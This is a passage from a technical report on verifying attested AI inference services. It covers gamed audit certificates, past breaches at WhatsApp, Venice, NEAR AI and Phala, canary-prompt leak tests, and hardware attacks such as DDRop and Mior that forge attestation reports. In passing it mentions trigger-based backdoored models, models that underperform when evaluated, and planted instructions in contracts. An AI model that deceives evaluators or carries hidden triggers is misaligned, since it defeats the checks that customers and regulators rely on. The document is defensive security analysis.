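Imamura acknowledges that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. A certificate therefore means only that one audit gave one result, and other audits may have failed. If the private model obeys 1% of planted instructions, it has a probability of 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13 of passing the test. If the operator runs the test 20 times, with a new random selection of contracts each time, the probability of at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.87^20 ≈ 0.94. Ordinary benchmark scores also vary by chance. In *Attestable Audits*, the same quantised model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, and 52.6% and 48.6% in two set-ups outside it. The paper attributes the variation to randomness in how the engine picks words.

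Imamura replies that relying parties should prescribe the audits and configurations they require, instead of accepting whatever certificates a developer presents. A missing certificate then counts as a failure. This stops the operator from choosing an easy test, but not from repeating the required test until the model passes. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that verifiers publish random challenges that expire, so that favourable runs cannot be picked out during inference. For the contract test, the operator could first publish the root hash of the weights. The auditor would then publish a random seed that determines which contracts are used and the engine's random choices. Repeating the test would give the same result, provided the engine's arithmetic is repeatable. If the operator adjusted the weights, they would no longer match the published hash.

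A model that honestly passes a single test run can still fail later, because a test only samples its behaviour. A model that obeys 1.5% of planted instructions has about a 5% chance of passing all 200 cases. With 1,000 cases, a model that obeys 0.3% has the same chance. These figures hold only for contracts like the ones in the test. A developer could train a model to leave out clauses only when a certain company's name appears, and it would pass any test that doesn't include the name. *Attestable Audits* also mentions models that deliberately underperform when someone is evaluating them.

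Code audits have a similar weakness. Writing text to an ordinary file is not the kind of security mistake Bandit looks for, so a secret gateway that saved every contract could receive a clean report. The developer can also run a public tool in private and rewrite the code until the tool finds nothing. For the claims about memory and tools, keeping the gateway public is much better than certifying a secret one. An operator that must keep a component secret can wrap it in public, measured code, as Proof-of-Guardrail does with a private agent.

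The tested set-up also has to match the one customers use. The benchmark program in *Attestable Audits* skipped prompts longer than the context window, which was 8,192 tokens for summaries and 4,096 for the other tasks, so it would not have tested a 30,000-token contract. The design also allows a provider to test a quantised copy and serve the full model. In the results above, the 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU than the quantised copy in the enclave, so one version's score is a poor substitute for the other's. A model that ignores planted instructions when it can only write a summary may also behave differently when it has a tool for searching a company register.

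Keeping the test secret creates a trade-off. If the operator knows the 200 contracts, it can train the model to handle those and no others. Bicakci keeps a grant agency's scoring rubric secret for a similar reason, since applicants could otherwise write proposals to suit the model. But customers who can't see a test can't judge whether it is any good. In *Attestable Audits*, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test in advance, and customers rely on their judgement. A single law firm is unlikely to have the time or expertise to design such a test, so a regulator or professional body would be better placed to prescribe one for all firms. Its requirements for the contract summariser might read:

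```
audit_program:   6c02… (public source, reproducible build)
test_contracts:  2d19… (hidden from the operator)
test_cases:      1,000
pass_mark:       no planted instruction obeyed
seed:            published after the weights' root hash
must_match:      weights, tokenizer, engine, flags,
                 system prompt, sampling settings, tools
```

Under the `must_match` line, the April service would fail the check until the operator repeated the test with the new prompt.

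## Audits and breaches of attested AI services

Engineers can get any of these designs wrong, and by late 2026 reviewers and attackers had shown how in real services. The faults they found fall into four kinds:

- Unmeasured input: something that affects the software enters the machine, and no measurement covers it.
- Unchecked evidence: the client could detect the problem from the attestation evidence but does not look, or does not ask for the evidence that would show it.
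- Vulnerable approved code: the report is accurate, but the software it identifies has a flaw.
- Unused protection: the operator has a TEE and lets traffic go around it.

### Inputs that no measurement covered

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but a feature that summarises messages needs their text. Meta runs this feature in confidential virtual machines on AMD's SEV-SNP with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, to prevent its own staff from seeing the messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

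One high-risk gap was that the virtual machine read environment variables from configuration files after the hardware had taken the launch measurement. The Linux variable `LD_PRELOAD` makes a program load an extra library when it starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to load code that sent every message to a secret server, and users' phones would still have received a valid attestation report.

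Meta now accepts only variables made of letters, digits and a few harmless symbols, and checks for dangerous variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`. This blocks the attack the auditors described. The filter is weaker than the contract summariser's complete measured list, because someone has to think of every dangerous name in advance. A variable that switches off a safeguard in the inference engine could pass the filter.

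The second gap was in the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware and how the operating system should use it. The hypervisor supplies these tables to a virtual machine, and WhatsApp's launch measurement did not cover them. Trail of Bits found that a malicious hypervisor could describe a fake device with access to any part of memory. The virtual machine would grant that access, letting the attacker read messages or encryption keys. Again, the attestation report would not have changed. Meta wrote its own bootloader, which checks signatures on the tables, and tampering with the tables now changes the measurement. The contract summariser's inventory has rows for disks and network interfaces but none for these tables, so its operator should add one.

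An audit of Venice, a company that resells access to AI models, found larger gaps. In Venice's encrypted tier, the customer's software encrypts each prompt to a key from an attested machine operated by another company, Phala. That machine decrypts the prompt and sends it through an attested router to a GPU server. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* reports that the decrypting machine builds its own code each time it starts, using a cache that survives restarts, so the attestation does not identify the exact program that results. The operator may also be able to add a key for remote login with full privileges, and the attestation does not show whether it has. The attested measurements also don't cover the model weights or the software that serves them.

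A customer of this tier has evidence that its prompt goes to a genuine TEE, but very little evidence of what happens there, so it could not rely on a claim of "no tools" or "no memory". An image like the contract summariser's, built in advance, fully measured and closed to remote login, would fix this. Bednar still considers this tier's evidence much better than an ordinary provider's promise not to log.

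### Evidence that the client did not check

AMD fixes security flaws through firmware updates, and WhatsApp's app checked the firmware's patch level. But it read the level from a field in the attestation report that the firmware itself writes, so an attacker who had taken over an old, flawed version could make it report a newer one. The danger was practical, because researchers have publicly extracted encryption keys from old SEV-SNP firmware.

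The client could have read the patch level from AMD's certificate for the signing key, which was better evidence because compromised firmware can't forge AMD's signature on it. A report with a higher patch level than its certificate is therefore a sign of an attack. Meta changed the app to read the certificate and to enforce minimum patch levels set in the app's own source code.

The app also accepted reports that contained no random number or timestamp. Trail of Bits points out that an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, then run a fake server anywhere. Users who reached that server would have sent it their messages, even long after Meta repaired the original machine. Meta responded by including the client's random value from the TLS handshake in each report. This stops replays, but it is one of seven binding methods that Sardar and colleagues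 later found open to relay attacks.

By launch, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. It also began publishing the identities of authorised hosts in external logs. Outsiders still could not fully reproduce its virtual machine images, so they had to take more on trust from Meta and the auditors than the contract summariser's customers would.

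These mistakes are common. Daniel Kang's research group audited six attested inference systems for *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* and identified nine classes of failure that recurred among them. Kang names three as examples. Each matters to a law firm that uses the contract summariser:

| Failure | Possible consequence for the firm | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Verification passes although the model is not the approved one | A cheaper model summarises the contract | Compare the measured root hash with the one for the named model |
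| Nobody checks the generation settings | A lower limit on length cuts the last risks from the summary | Measure the settings, and reject requests that change them |
| No evidence that the CPU and GPU took part in the same inference | An unprotected GPU processes the contract | Put the GPU's report in the hash that the CPU signs |

In all three, a program can print "verified" and give no hint of what it left out.

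Venice's route has the same weakness between two machines. According to Bednar, the decrypting machine checks the next machine's attestation and records the result, but on this route it sends the prompt even if the check fails. The record may help an investigator later, but only after the data has gone. The measured settings also permit public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests. The attestation evidence shows these settings, but this helps a customer only if its software has a rule to reject them.

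### Flaws in approved code

NEAR AI, another provider of attested inference, ran models with SGLang, an open-source inference engine. SGLang has a control route for updating a model's weights, which can execute data it receives as code. Operators are supposed to protect this route with an administrator's password, but Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that NEAR AI's configuration never set one. The only barrier was NEAR AI's own proxy, which passed customers' requests to the engine, and a flaw in it let an outside request through. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used the missing password and the proxy flaw to run malicious code inside the TEE.

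The hardware worked as its makers promise, and attestation was never meant to cover this fault. A customer who checked the report on 7 November would have found the approved release, which contained the fault.

To fix the vulnerability, the operator has to correct the proxy and set the password, and clients have to stop accepting the old measurement. If clients keep accepting it, an operator could return to the vulnerable image, perhaps just to undo a faulty update, and still pass every check.

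A weight-update route also weakens claims about which model is running, because anyone who reaches it may be able to replace the weights in memory while the disk's root hash stays correct. The contract summariser's design would limit the damage, because malicious code in its isolated engine could not send contracts directly to an outside server, though the code could still hide one firm's text in the reply to another request.

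Venice's second problem was in how it returned answers to customers. The customer's software sends a public key with each prompt, and the attested machine encrypts the answer to that key. In Venice's format, the key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, in a section that Venice's own server rewrites every time. KTibow, a security researcher, reported in November that an insider, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute a different key and read the answers. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could also insert an instruction to repeat the conversation, which would expose the customer's side too.

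No attestation report would reveal the swap, because the measured code still runs as its developers wrote it, even though it encrypts the answer for the wrong person. To prevent this, the customer's software has to put the key inside the encrypted request, and the encryption has to cover the whole request so that the machine rejects any addition. Measuring the key at launch would not work, since each customer has a different one. Miller says an insider or intruder could exploit the fault but reports no case of anyone doing so. The contract summariser's gateway, which encrypts each summary before sending it, needs the same precaution.

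### Canary prompts and an unused TEE

The most damaging evidence of November 2026 came from a test that did not involve attestation. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) describes running the test for the security company Dragos by sending AI providers two million prompts that contained fake secrets, called canaries. Each prompt had a unique web address and a set of fake keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. When someone visited an address or tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

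*OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the results by the anoni.net community, reports that at least three providers showed signs of a breach, and all three learned of it from the researchers. At one of them, intruders had taken every canary prompt sent during several short periods, and someone tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen prompts included some that the researchers had marked for zero data retention. The researchers also found sellers on a resale marketplace who could read customers' prompts by switching on logging. These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections.

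Some leaks happened without an intruder. One Chinese AI lab's systems collected the web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. MiniMax, an AI developer, acknowledged on 24 November that its security monitoring had stored addresses from forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. The company switched the monitoring off on the routes it had identified and deleted the stored addresses. The case is relevant to operators that claim "no outbound connections" because a security tool broke the equivalent promise here. A reviewer who checked only the tools available to the model would have missed it.

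Many of the prompts passed through OpenRouter, an aggregator that forwards requests to other companies' models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the company dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter removed some of the 125 as a precaution. It is adapting the canary method for regular use, and an endpoint must pass validation before it returns to the list.

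OpenRouter did not name the three providers. Miller, citing a post on X, says they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Phala stands out because it runs models only in TEEs and presents the TEE as proof that it keeps no data. Its breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Kang notes that the attacker could read customers' requests while the hardware worked as designed.

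Attestation was bypassed, and Miller argues that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production traffic went through software left in bypass mode.

The attestation report has a field that shows whether the hardware's debug mode is on, but no field for a bypass mode in ordinary software. The safest fix is to leave such a mode out of the production image. If it has to stay, measurements must cover the setting that turns it on, and the client must refuse to send anything when the setting is wrong or the report is missing. This is hard for customers who come through an aggregator, because their requests often pass through several companies, each able to read the full text, before any TEE is involved.

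Phala's presence among the three is weak evidence about how attested services compare with others when the protection is on. Providers that use TEEs handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, by Miller's count, so even one case is more than their share. But three cases are a tiny sample, and Phala's concerns a server on which the protection was off.

Canaries reveal only that somebody used the contents of a prompt, so they don't detect a provider that secretly stores prompts without using them, or a thief who never tries the planted keys. But they test the whole path, including dashboards, resellers and monitoring tools that attestation reports don't cover. A law firm could put a unique web address in a test contract and send the contract to the summariser every week. A single visit to that address would disprove the operator's claims even if the hashes matched, but a year without visits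 would not prove them.

### What attestation did in each case

An attestation fails when the hardware signs a false statement. It is bypassed when the statement is true but an attacker gets around the protection, or a client accepts the statement as proof of a different computation. Other faults are outside what attestation is meant to cover.

| Case | Kind of fault | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: environment variables and hardware tables | Unmeasured input | Bypassed |
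| Venice: code built at start-up, possible remote login | Unmeasured input | Bypassed |
| WhatsApp: patch level | Unchecked evidence | Could have failed, since old firmware could sign a false level |
| WhatsApp: replayed reports | Unchecked evidence | Bypassed |
| Six-system audit: model, settings, CPU and GPU | Unchecked evidence | Bypassed |
| Venice: failed check does not stop the prompt | Unchecked evidence | Bypassed |
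| NEAR AI: SGLang and the proxy | Vulnerable approved code | Never meant to cover it |
| Venice: key for the answer | Vulnerable approved code | Never meant to cover it |
| Phala: bypass mode | Unused protection | Bypassed |

The cases differ in how serious they are as evidence. Attackers broke into Phala's and NEAR AI's systems. Auditors found the WhatsApp faults, which attackers could have exploited, before any user depended on the service, and the Venice findings also come from reviewers.

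### Negative tests

Developers usually test that a correct system works. A negative test supplies something wrong and passes only if the system refuses it. Trail of Bits believes that such tests could have caught many of the WhatsApp issues. The cases above suggest eight:

| The tester… | Required result | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an environment variable, a disk or a hardware table at start-up | The measurement changes or the machine won't start | WhatsApp |
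| Presents a report with a higher patch level than its certificate | The client rejects it | WhatsApp |
| Replays yesterday's report | The client rejects it | WhatsApp |
| Swaps the model, a generation setting or the GPU's report | The client rejects the evidence | Six-system audit |
| Makes the next machine's attestation fail | The gateway forwards nothing | Venice |
| Turns on each development mode, then removes the report altogether | The client sends nothing | Phala |
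| Sends requests to the engine's control routes | The proxy refuses, and so does the engine | NEAR AI |
| Changes each unencrypted part of a request | The machine rejects it, or the change has no effect on who can read the answer | Venice |

A test of control routes has to try each layer separately. If a tester had sent an ordinary request, NEAR AI's proxy might have rejected it, and the tester would have concluded that the route was safe. Sending the same request from the proxy's position would have shown that the engine had no protection of its own.

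Several tests need false evidence, but a tester can't forge AMD's signature. Testers usually create a substitute root certificate and have the client trust it during the test. This is risky because a client with a switch for trusting the test certificate has a bypass mode much like Phala's. The contract summariser's developers should compile a separate test version of the client and keep the switch out of the version that law firms use.

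The operator should repeat all the tests for every release, since an update can undo a fix. Customers can run some of them without special access, such as replaying an old report to their own software or altering a request on its way out.

### Implementation gaps and the limits of review

Trail of Bits concludes that the WhatsApp findings were "implementation and deployment gaps" rather than fundamental flaws in TEEs. Most of the evidence fits this conclusion. Nobody in these cases had to defeat the processor's isolation, and the repairs were ordinary engineering: a password, a stricter check, and a key moved inside an encrypted message. The firm also expects other deployments to repeat the same mistakes, and the six-system audit supports that expectation.

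Meta's replay fix fits that account less well, because its weakness to relay attacks was in the protocol's design and careful coding would not have removed it.

Venice's answer key also raises doubt about whether reviewers can find such gaps in time. Miller reports that four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had looked at the same code and missed the flaw. The attack on NEAR AI also used faults that a reviewer had nearly caught. The reviewer, teemoon, makes an app for NEAR AI's service and had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. It noted in August that the control routes required no password and in September that only the proxy protected them, but by its own account it "missed both steps of the chain".

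Four reviews sound like strong assurance, but their value depends on how independent they are. *Who Audits Whom* treats auditors who share tools or other components as liable to fail together. A simplified version of the idea shows the effect. Let p be the chance that one reviewer misses a flaw, n the number of reviewers, and g the chance that a shared blind spot hides it from all of them. Then

P(all miss) = g + (1 − g)pⁿ

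If each reviewer has a 50% chance of missing the flaw (p = 0.5) and they share no blind spot, all four miss it about 6% of the time. If the chance of a shared blind spot (g) is 0.3, all four miss it 34% of the time, and forty reviewers would still all miss it 30% of the time. These values are invented, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) says that nobody can yet estimate the real rates. But the formula explains why a fifth review of the same code by the same method may add very little.

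People discuss the Venice case because reviewers missed the flaw, while flaws that the first reviewer catches get little attention, so the case doesn't show how often reviews fail. The reviewers were also volunteers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, a framework that NEAR AI and Phala depend on, and through them Venice's encrypted tier. None of the providers Miller knows of offers a bug bounty that covers its private inference. WhatsApp's paid audit found eight high-severity issues before launch, so better-funded review might have done better here too.

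"Implementation gap" is therefore a fair description of most of these faults, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because customers depend on the implementation and the attestation report looks the same before and after someone finds the gap. Public code at least let outsiders inspect it, and KTibow eventually found the flaw. The contract summariser's operator should pay for reviews that use different methods. One reviewer could read the gateway and boot program line by line. Another, without seeing the first reviewer's notes, could be given only the running service and the list of claims, and try to show that the claims are false.

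## Attacks on the hardware and trust in the chip maker

Every check described so far relies on the processor to measure software correctly and keep its signing key secret. This is a fairly safe assumption when a bank rents a confidential virtual machine, because the cloud company would gain little by attacking its own servers and would risk its reputation. The assumption is less safe when an AI company has to prove that it is keeping within limits, because the company benefits if a false report is accepted, and it often owns the servers or controls the building that houses them.

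This also makes forged attestation reports the main danger. A thief wants to read the memory of someone else's virtual machine, but an operator that wants to serve a cheaper model or keep copies of contracts does not need to break into the approved machine. It can run any software on another machine, as long as that machine's report describes the approved image.

### What memory encryption leaves out

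On large servers, the ciphertext that a TEE sends to main memory depends on three things:

C = E(k, a, d)

Here k is a secret key, a the address in memory and d the data. Nothing in the formula depends on time, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and anyone watching the connection can recognise repeats. The processor also decrypts an old ciphertext that stays in memory after it should have changed, without detecting that it is out of date. The missing guarantee is called freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. In a dissertation at the University of Lübeck, Wilke exploits this kind of encryption on AMD's SEV-SNP. Watching the ciphertext revealed information about the data, and brief physical access to the memory modules led to forged attestation reports.

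A counter that rises with every write would solve both problems, but the processor would need the current count for every location. A server with 2^40 bytes of memory (about 1.1 TB), divided into 64-byte blocks, has about 17 billion blocks. At seven bytes per count, the counts would fill 120 GB, far more than fits on a chip. The server would have to keep them in ordinary memory, protected by a tree of hashes like the one dm-verity uses for the weights. It would also have to update the tree at every write, which dm-verity avoids because the weights never change.

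### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the processor. Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but three attacks in 2025 showed that it could be far lower.

Researchers built the Battering RAM interposer for $50, according to SecurityWeek, and used it to break the protection of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. KU Leuven (2025), where several of the researchers are based, warned that people with physical access, such as data centre maintenance staff, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

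The WireTap attack only reads DDR4 memory traffic, but this is enough to recover the key that an SGX machine uses to sign attestation reports. Anyone with that key can pass as genuine SGX hardware, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

TEE.fail extended this approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted cryptographic keys from TDX and SEV-SNP machines. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the attack can also obtain attestation keys. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that the attack takes three minutes and also requires a compromised operating system kernel.

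Schneier includes NVIDIA's confidential computing among the protections that TEE.fail defeats, although the interposer isn't connected to the GPU. In the contract summariser's design, the CPU's signature links the GPU's report to the connection. An operator with a stolen CPU key could forge that signature, attach a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere and run the model on an unprotected GPU.

A stolen key can sign reports for any number of servers, but its certificate identifies the one processor or server it belongs to. If an operator used one key for a thousand servers, they would all present the same identity. A single customer, such as a law firm, would not notice, but a regulator could compare the number of identities with the number of machines. The host of an AMD server can blank the CHIP_ID field, so the regulator should reject reports without it.

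### DDRop

De Meulemeester and colleagues, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, disclosed the DDRop attack in September 2026. Its parts cost $159, not counting research or assembly. The attacker also needs one brief visit to the server and control of its hypervisor and BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. After the visit, the attacker can do everything else in software. An operator that owns its servers already has this access.

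DDRop exploits the lack of freshness by blocking chosen writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers call it the first interposer attack on DDR5 that interferes with memory instead of only observing it, and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

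The results on TDX depend partly on its memory settings:

| Result on TDX | Default mode | Optional mode with cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reading another virtual machine's memory | Shown | Not shown |
| Switching another virtual machine into debug mode | Shown; each attempt had a 50% chance of success | Not shown |
| Forging the launch measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine | Works | Works |

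The last row matters most for operational bounds. The attacker starts a rogue virtual machine and replaces its recorded measurement with that of an approved one. Intel's firmware then issues a valid report containing the false value. In the contract summariser example, the report would show the correct launch measurement while the running image stored every contract. Intel would have no stolen key to revoke, because the attack doesn't involve stealing one.

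The debug result also undermines the law firm's check that debug mode is off. The attacker can copy the victim's memory and then restore the original settings, so a report can still show debug mode off after the host has read that memory.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can make a protected virtual machine on SEV-SNP continue with old memory contents, but they report forged attestation only on TDX. A separate attack disclosed two months later forged AMD's attestation reports without an interposer, so the DDRop results are not a reason to prefer AMD.

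### Mior and Skyfall

*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP by a team at ETH Zurich. The attacker needs a plug-in device, such as a graphics card, and control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. AMD's security processor normally sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Mior leaves part of that table unprotected, even though start-up appears to finish normally.

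The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two tests on an EPYC 9135, one of AMD's recent server processors. In one, researchers turned on debugging in a protected virtual machine and could read and change its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In the other, they gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and the attestation reports then described the harmless image. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. The researchers consider two earlier generations of AMD processor potentially affected but did not test them.

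The same article describes Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google that requires control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine whose kernel they had altered to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. This is weaker evidence than a theft from an unmodified machine, although they say an existing technique would replace the pause. Leaked keys matter even to a service with public weights, because an attacker needs only the service's private key to carry out the relay attack on attested connections.

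| Attack | What the attacker needs | Systems | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Interposer | SGX, SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Interposer | SGX with DDR4 | A key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Interposer, control of the kernel | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Cryptographic keys, in some cases for attestation |
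| DDRop, 2026 | Interposer, control of hypervisor and BIOS | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, a false measurement in a valid report |
| Mior, 2026 | Control of hypervisor and BIOS, plug-in device | SEV-SNP | A false measurement in a valid report |
| Skyfall, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | SEV-SNP | Secrets from the virtual machine |

### Which attacks the chip makers promise to stop

AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP", according to its response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave the same answer about attackers with access to a server's motherboard in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise keeps the company's earlier position that such interposer attacks are out of scope.

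AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that might let someone run code on the company's security processor. AMD places the attack outside its threat model but issued fixes anyway.

By contrast, Mior's researchers argue that AMD's own threat model tells users to distrust the BIOS, and AMD lists firmware dated 12 August 2026 as a defence against the attack. AMD planned to send the complete platform firmware to server makers in December, and customers then have to wait for their server's maker to release a BIOS update. For an earlier fault in the same memory-routing system, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept in a report. Law firms should raise the minimum version in their own policies as soon as AMD publishes one for Mior.

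Excluding physical attacks is a reasonable commercial choice for a bank that rents from a large cloud, but it suits an operator that attests its own servers poorly, because the one party the customer suspects has physical access to them. A service that advertises "not even we can read your data" may promise more than the chip maker does. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticizes such "exaggerated promises" from companies that use TEEs.

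### The chip maker's keys and firmware

Even with perfect memory protection, the customer has to trust the company that made the chip. Anyone who controlled AMD's root key could certify a key generated on a laptop, and every report signed with that laptop key would pass verification. Intel and NVIDIA have similar power over their own products.

A verifier must also trust the chip maker's firmware. An SEV-SNP report identifies the firmware by version number, not by hash. If AMD signed a special build with the usual number, a verifier could not tell it from the public release. Intel's TDX report includes a hash of the module that manages confidential virtual machines, but not of all the microcode beneath it.

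The signature check on firmware can also fail. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google published its discovery in February 2025 that AMD validated microcode signatures with an insecure hash function. Someone other than AMD could therefore have loaded malicious microcode under SEV-SNP.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes software that extracted a secret seed from EPYC Milan chips, an older generation of AMD server processors. The chip's signing key depends on this seed and the firmware version, so a verifier can normally shut out an attacker who has learned the key for version 20 by requiring version 21. But an attacker who has the seed can get the key for every version, so raising the minimum doesn't help. Verifiers have to reject the individual chip, if they know its seed was stolen, or else the whole generation.

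Customers depend on outside researchers to find such faults, since much of the firmware is closed. Intel used to pay up to $100,000 per flaw, but Downing (2026) reported in *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw* that the payments appeared to have stopped, with no reason given. Intel's new disclosure programme offers no rewards. University researchers will probably continue, but independent researchers have less reason to spend months on Intel's firmware.

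Law enforcement or governments could also compel access to a server, which De Meulemeester and colleagues list among the ways an attacker might reach one, along with dishonest staff and tampering during delivery. A court could instead order a chip maker to certify a false key or sign altered firmware. The customer would see a valid certificate chain in either case.

### Guarded buildings, approved chips and proof of location

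Most defences against physical attack restrict who can reach the server. This works best if someone other than the party under suspicion guards it. If the contract summariser's operator rents its machine from a large cloud company, the operator cannot install an interposer or change the BIOS without help from that company's staff. If the operator owns the building, the guards work for it, and customers would need outside inspectors or tamper-evident seals. Guards also cannot protect against a board installed before delivery.

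A list of approved processors prevents an attacker from using a key stolen somewhere else. Suppose one chip in 100,000 worldwide has a stolen key, and a verifier accepts any of a million chips. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one accepted key is in the wrong hands is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

If the verifier accepts only the eight chips in the service's own data centre, the chance falls to about 0.008%. These rates are invented, and the calculation covers only thefts by strangers. Restricting which chips the verifier accepts gives no protection if the operator attacks its own eight.

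Proof of location can show that a machine is near a trusted site. Nothing travels faster than light, so a machine that answers a challenge within time t is at most

d = ct / 2

away, where c is about 300 km per millisecond. An answer within one millisecond places the machine within 150 km. However, the SGX signatures in the *Laminator* tests took 23 to 32 milliseconds, long enough for a distance of 3,450 to 4,800 km. A practical system would therefore have to time a quicker reply from a key that the hardware attested in advance. Even a precise location doesn't show who can open the server, and an attacker with a stolen key can place an impostor nearby.

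### Stronger memory, several vendors and open designs

Operators on TDX can turn on cryptographic integrity now. It limits DDRop's effect on other people's virtual machines, but the forged measurement still works, so customers who worry about the operator gain little. Closing that gap requires freshness, which uses memory and reduces speed, as described above. Chip makers sell protection against physical attack for other markets. AMD announced tamper-resistant Versal chips in November 2026 (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). These are separate from the EPYC processors that run SEV-SNP.

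Using two vendors makes a secret change of model much harder but a leak more likely. Suppose an operator runs each request on both an AMD and an Intel machine, and the customer compares the answers. If each platform has an independent 5% chance of compromise, the chance that both are compromised is 0.05² = 0.25%. But both machines process the contract, so the chance that at least one leaks it rises to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. The comparison also requires repeatable arithmetic. The risks may not be independent either, because both machines would probably use NVIDIA GPUs, and a government with power over one of these American companies is likely to have power over all three.

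There will also be fewer technologies to choose from. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX but support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. Tools that run in SGX, such as Imamura's audit prototype, will eventually have to move to another technology.

Open designs reduce the need to trust closed hardware, because outsiders can look for flaws in their circuits and firmware. OpenTitan is a public design for a security chip that can check and measure the first software a machine runs. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, is a public design for a similar component inside a larger processor or GPU.

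Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it. Someone also has to give each chip its identity and certify its key, so verifiers still have to trust the manufacturer. Neither design adds freshness to the main memory, so a server with Caliptra could measure its firmware correctly and still be open to an attack like DDRop.

### Three adversaries

The price of parts would not deter a provider that wants to save money, since 1,000 DDRop kits would cost about $159,000. Staffing is a larger obstacle, because employees would have to fit the boards, maintain a second version of the service and keep quiet, and anyone who found a board would have clear evidence of fraud. An attack like Mior leaves no extra board to find, so prompt firmware updates matter even where guards are reliable.

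DDRop requires both a visit to the server and control of its software, so an insider can carry it out alone only if the company gives one person both kinds of access. If the company splits them between a technician and a remote administrator, a state can still recruit or compel both people, and may also be able to compel the chip maker.

| Adversary | Likely methods | How far attestation holds | What helps most |
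|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting provider | Swaps the model, shortens the context or stores prompts; if it owns the servers, may also alter firmware or hardware | Well on machines rented from an independent cloud. On its own machines, it turns a quiet change of settings into deliberate, provable tampering | An independent host, current firmware, approved chips, inspections |
| Insider | Uses administrator access, a brief visit to the server, or both | Well against one remote administrator on patched machines. Poorly against someone with physical access and control of the host | Separate staff for the building and the software, guards, sealed servers |
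| State | Compels the operator, data centre or chip maker; intercepts deliveries; pays for new attacks | Poorly against a state with legal power over the chip maker or the building. It raises the cost for other states but cannot rule them out | Hosts and vendors under different governments, open designs, evidence from outside the machine |

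## Detecting what runs outside the attested machines

Suppose the contract summariser's operator keeps its approved machine running and starts a second one with the same model, a database of contracts and a web-search tool. The approved machine's report is still true and passes every check. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can always start another confidential virtual machine that runs a different model or skips all monitoring, and that neither machine can see into the other.

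A law firm that checks every connection is still protected, but the operator can send other firms' contracts to the second machine if those firms don't check. A regulator who wants to know that the operator runs no unrestricted model anywhere can't learn this from valid reports, because each report describes one TEE and no number of them shows that there are no other machines (the completeness problem).

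### One percent of a data centre

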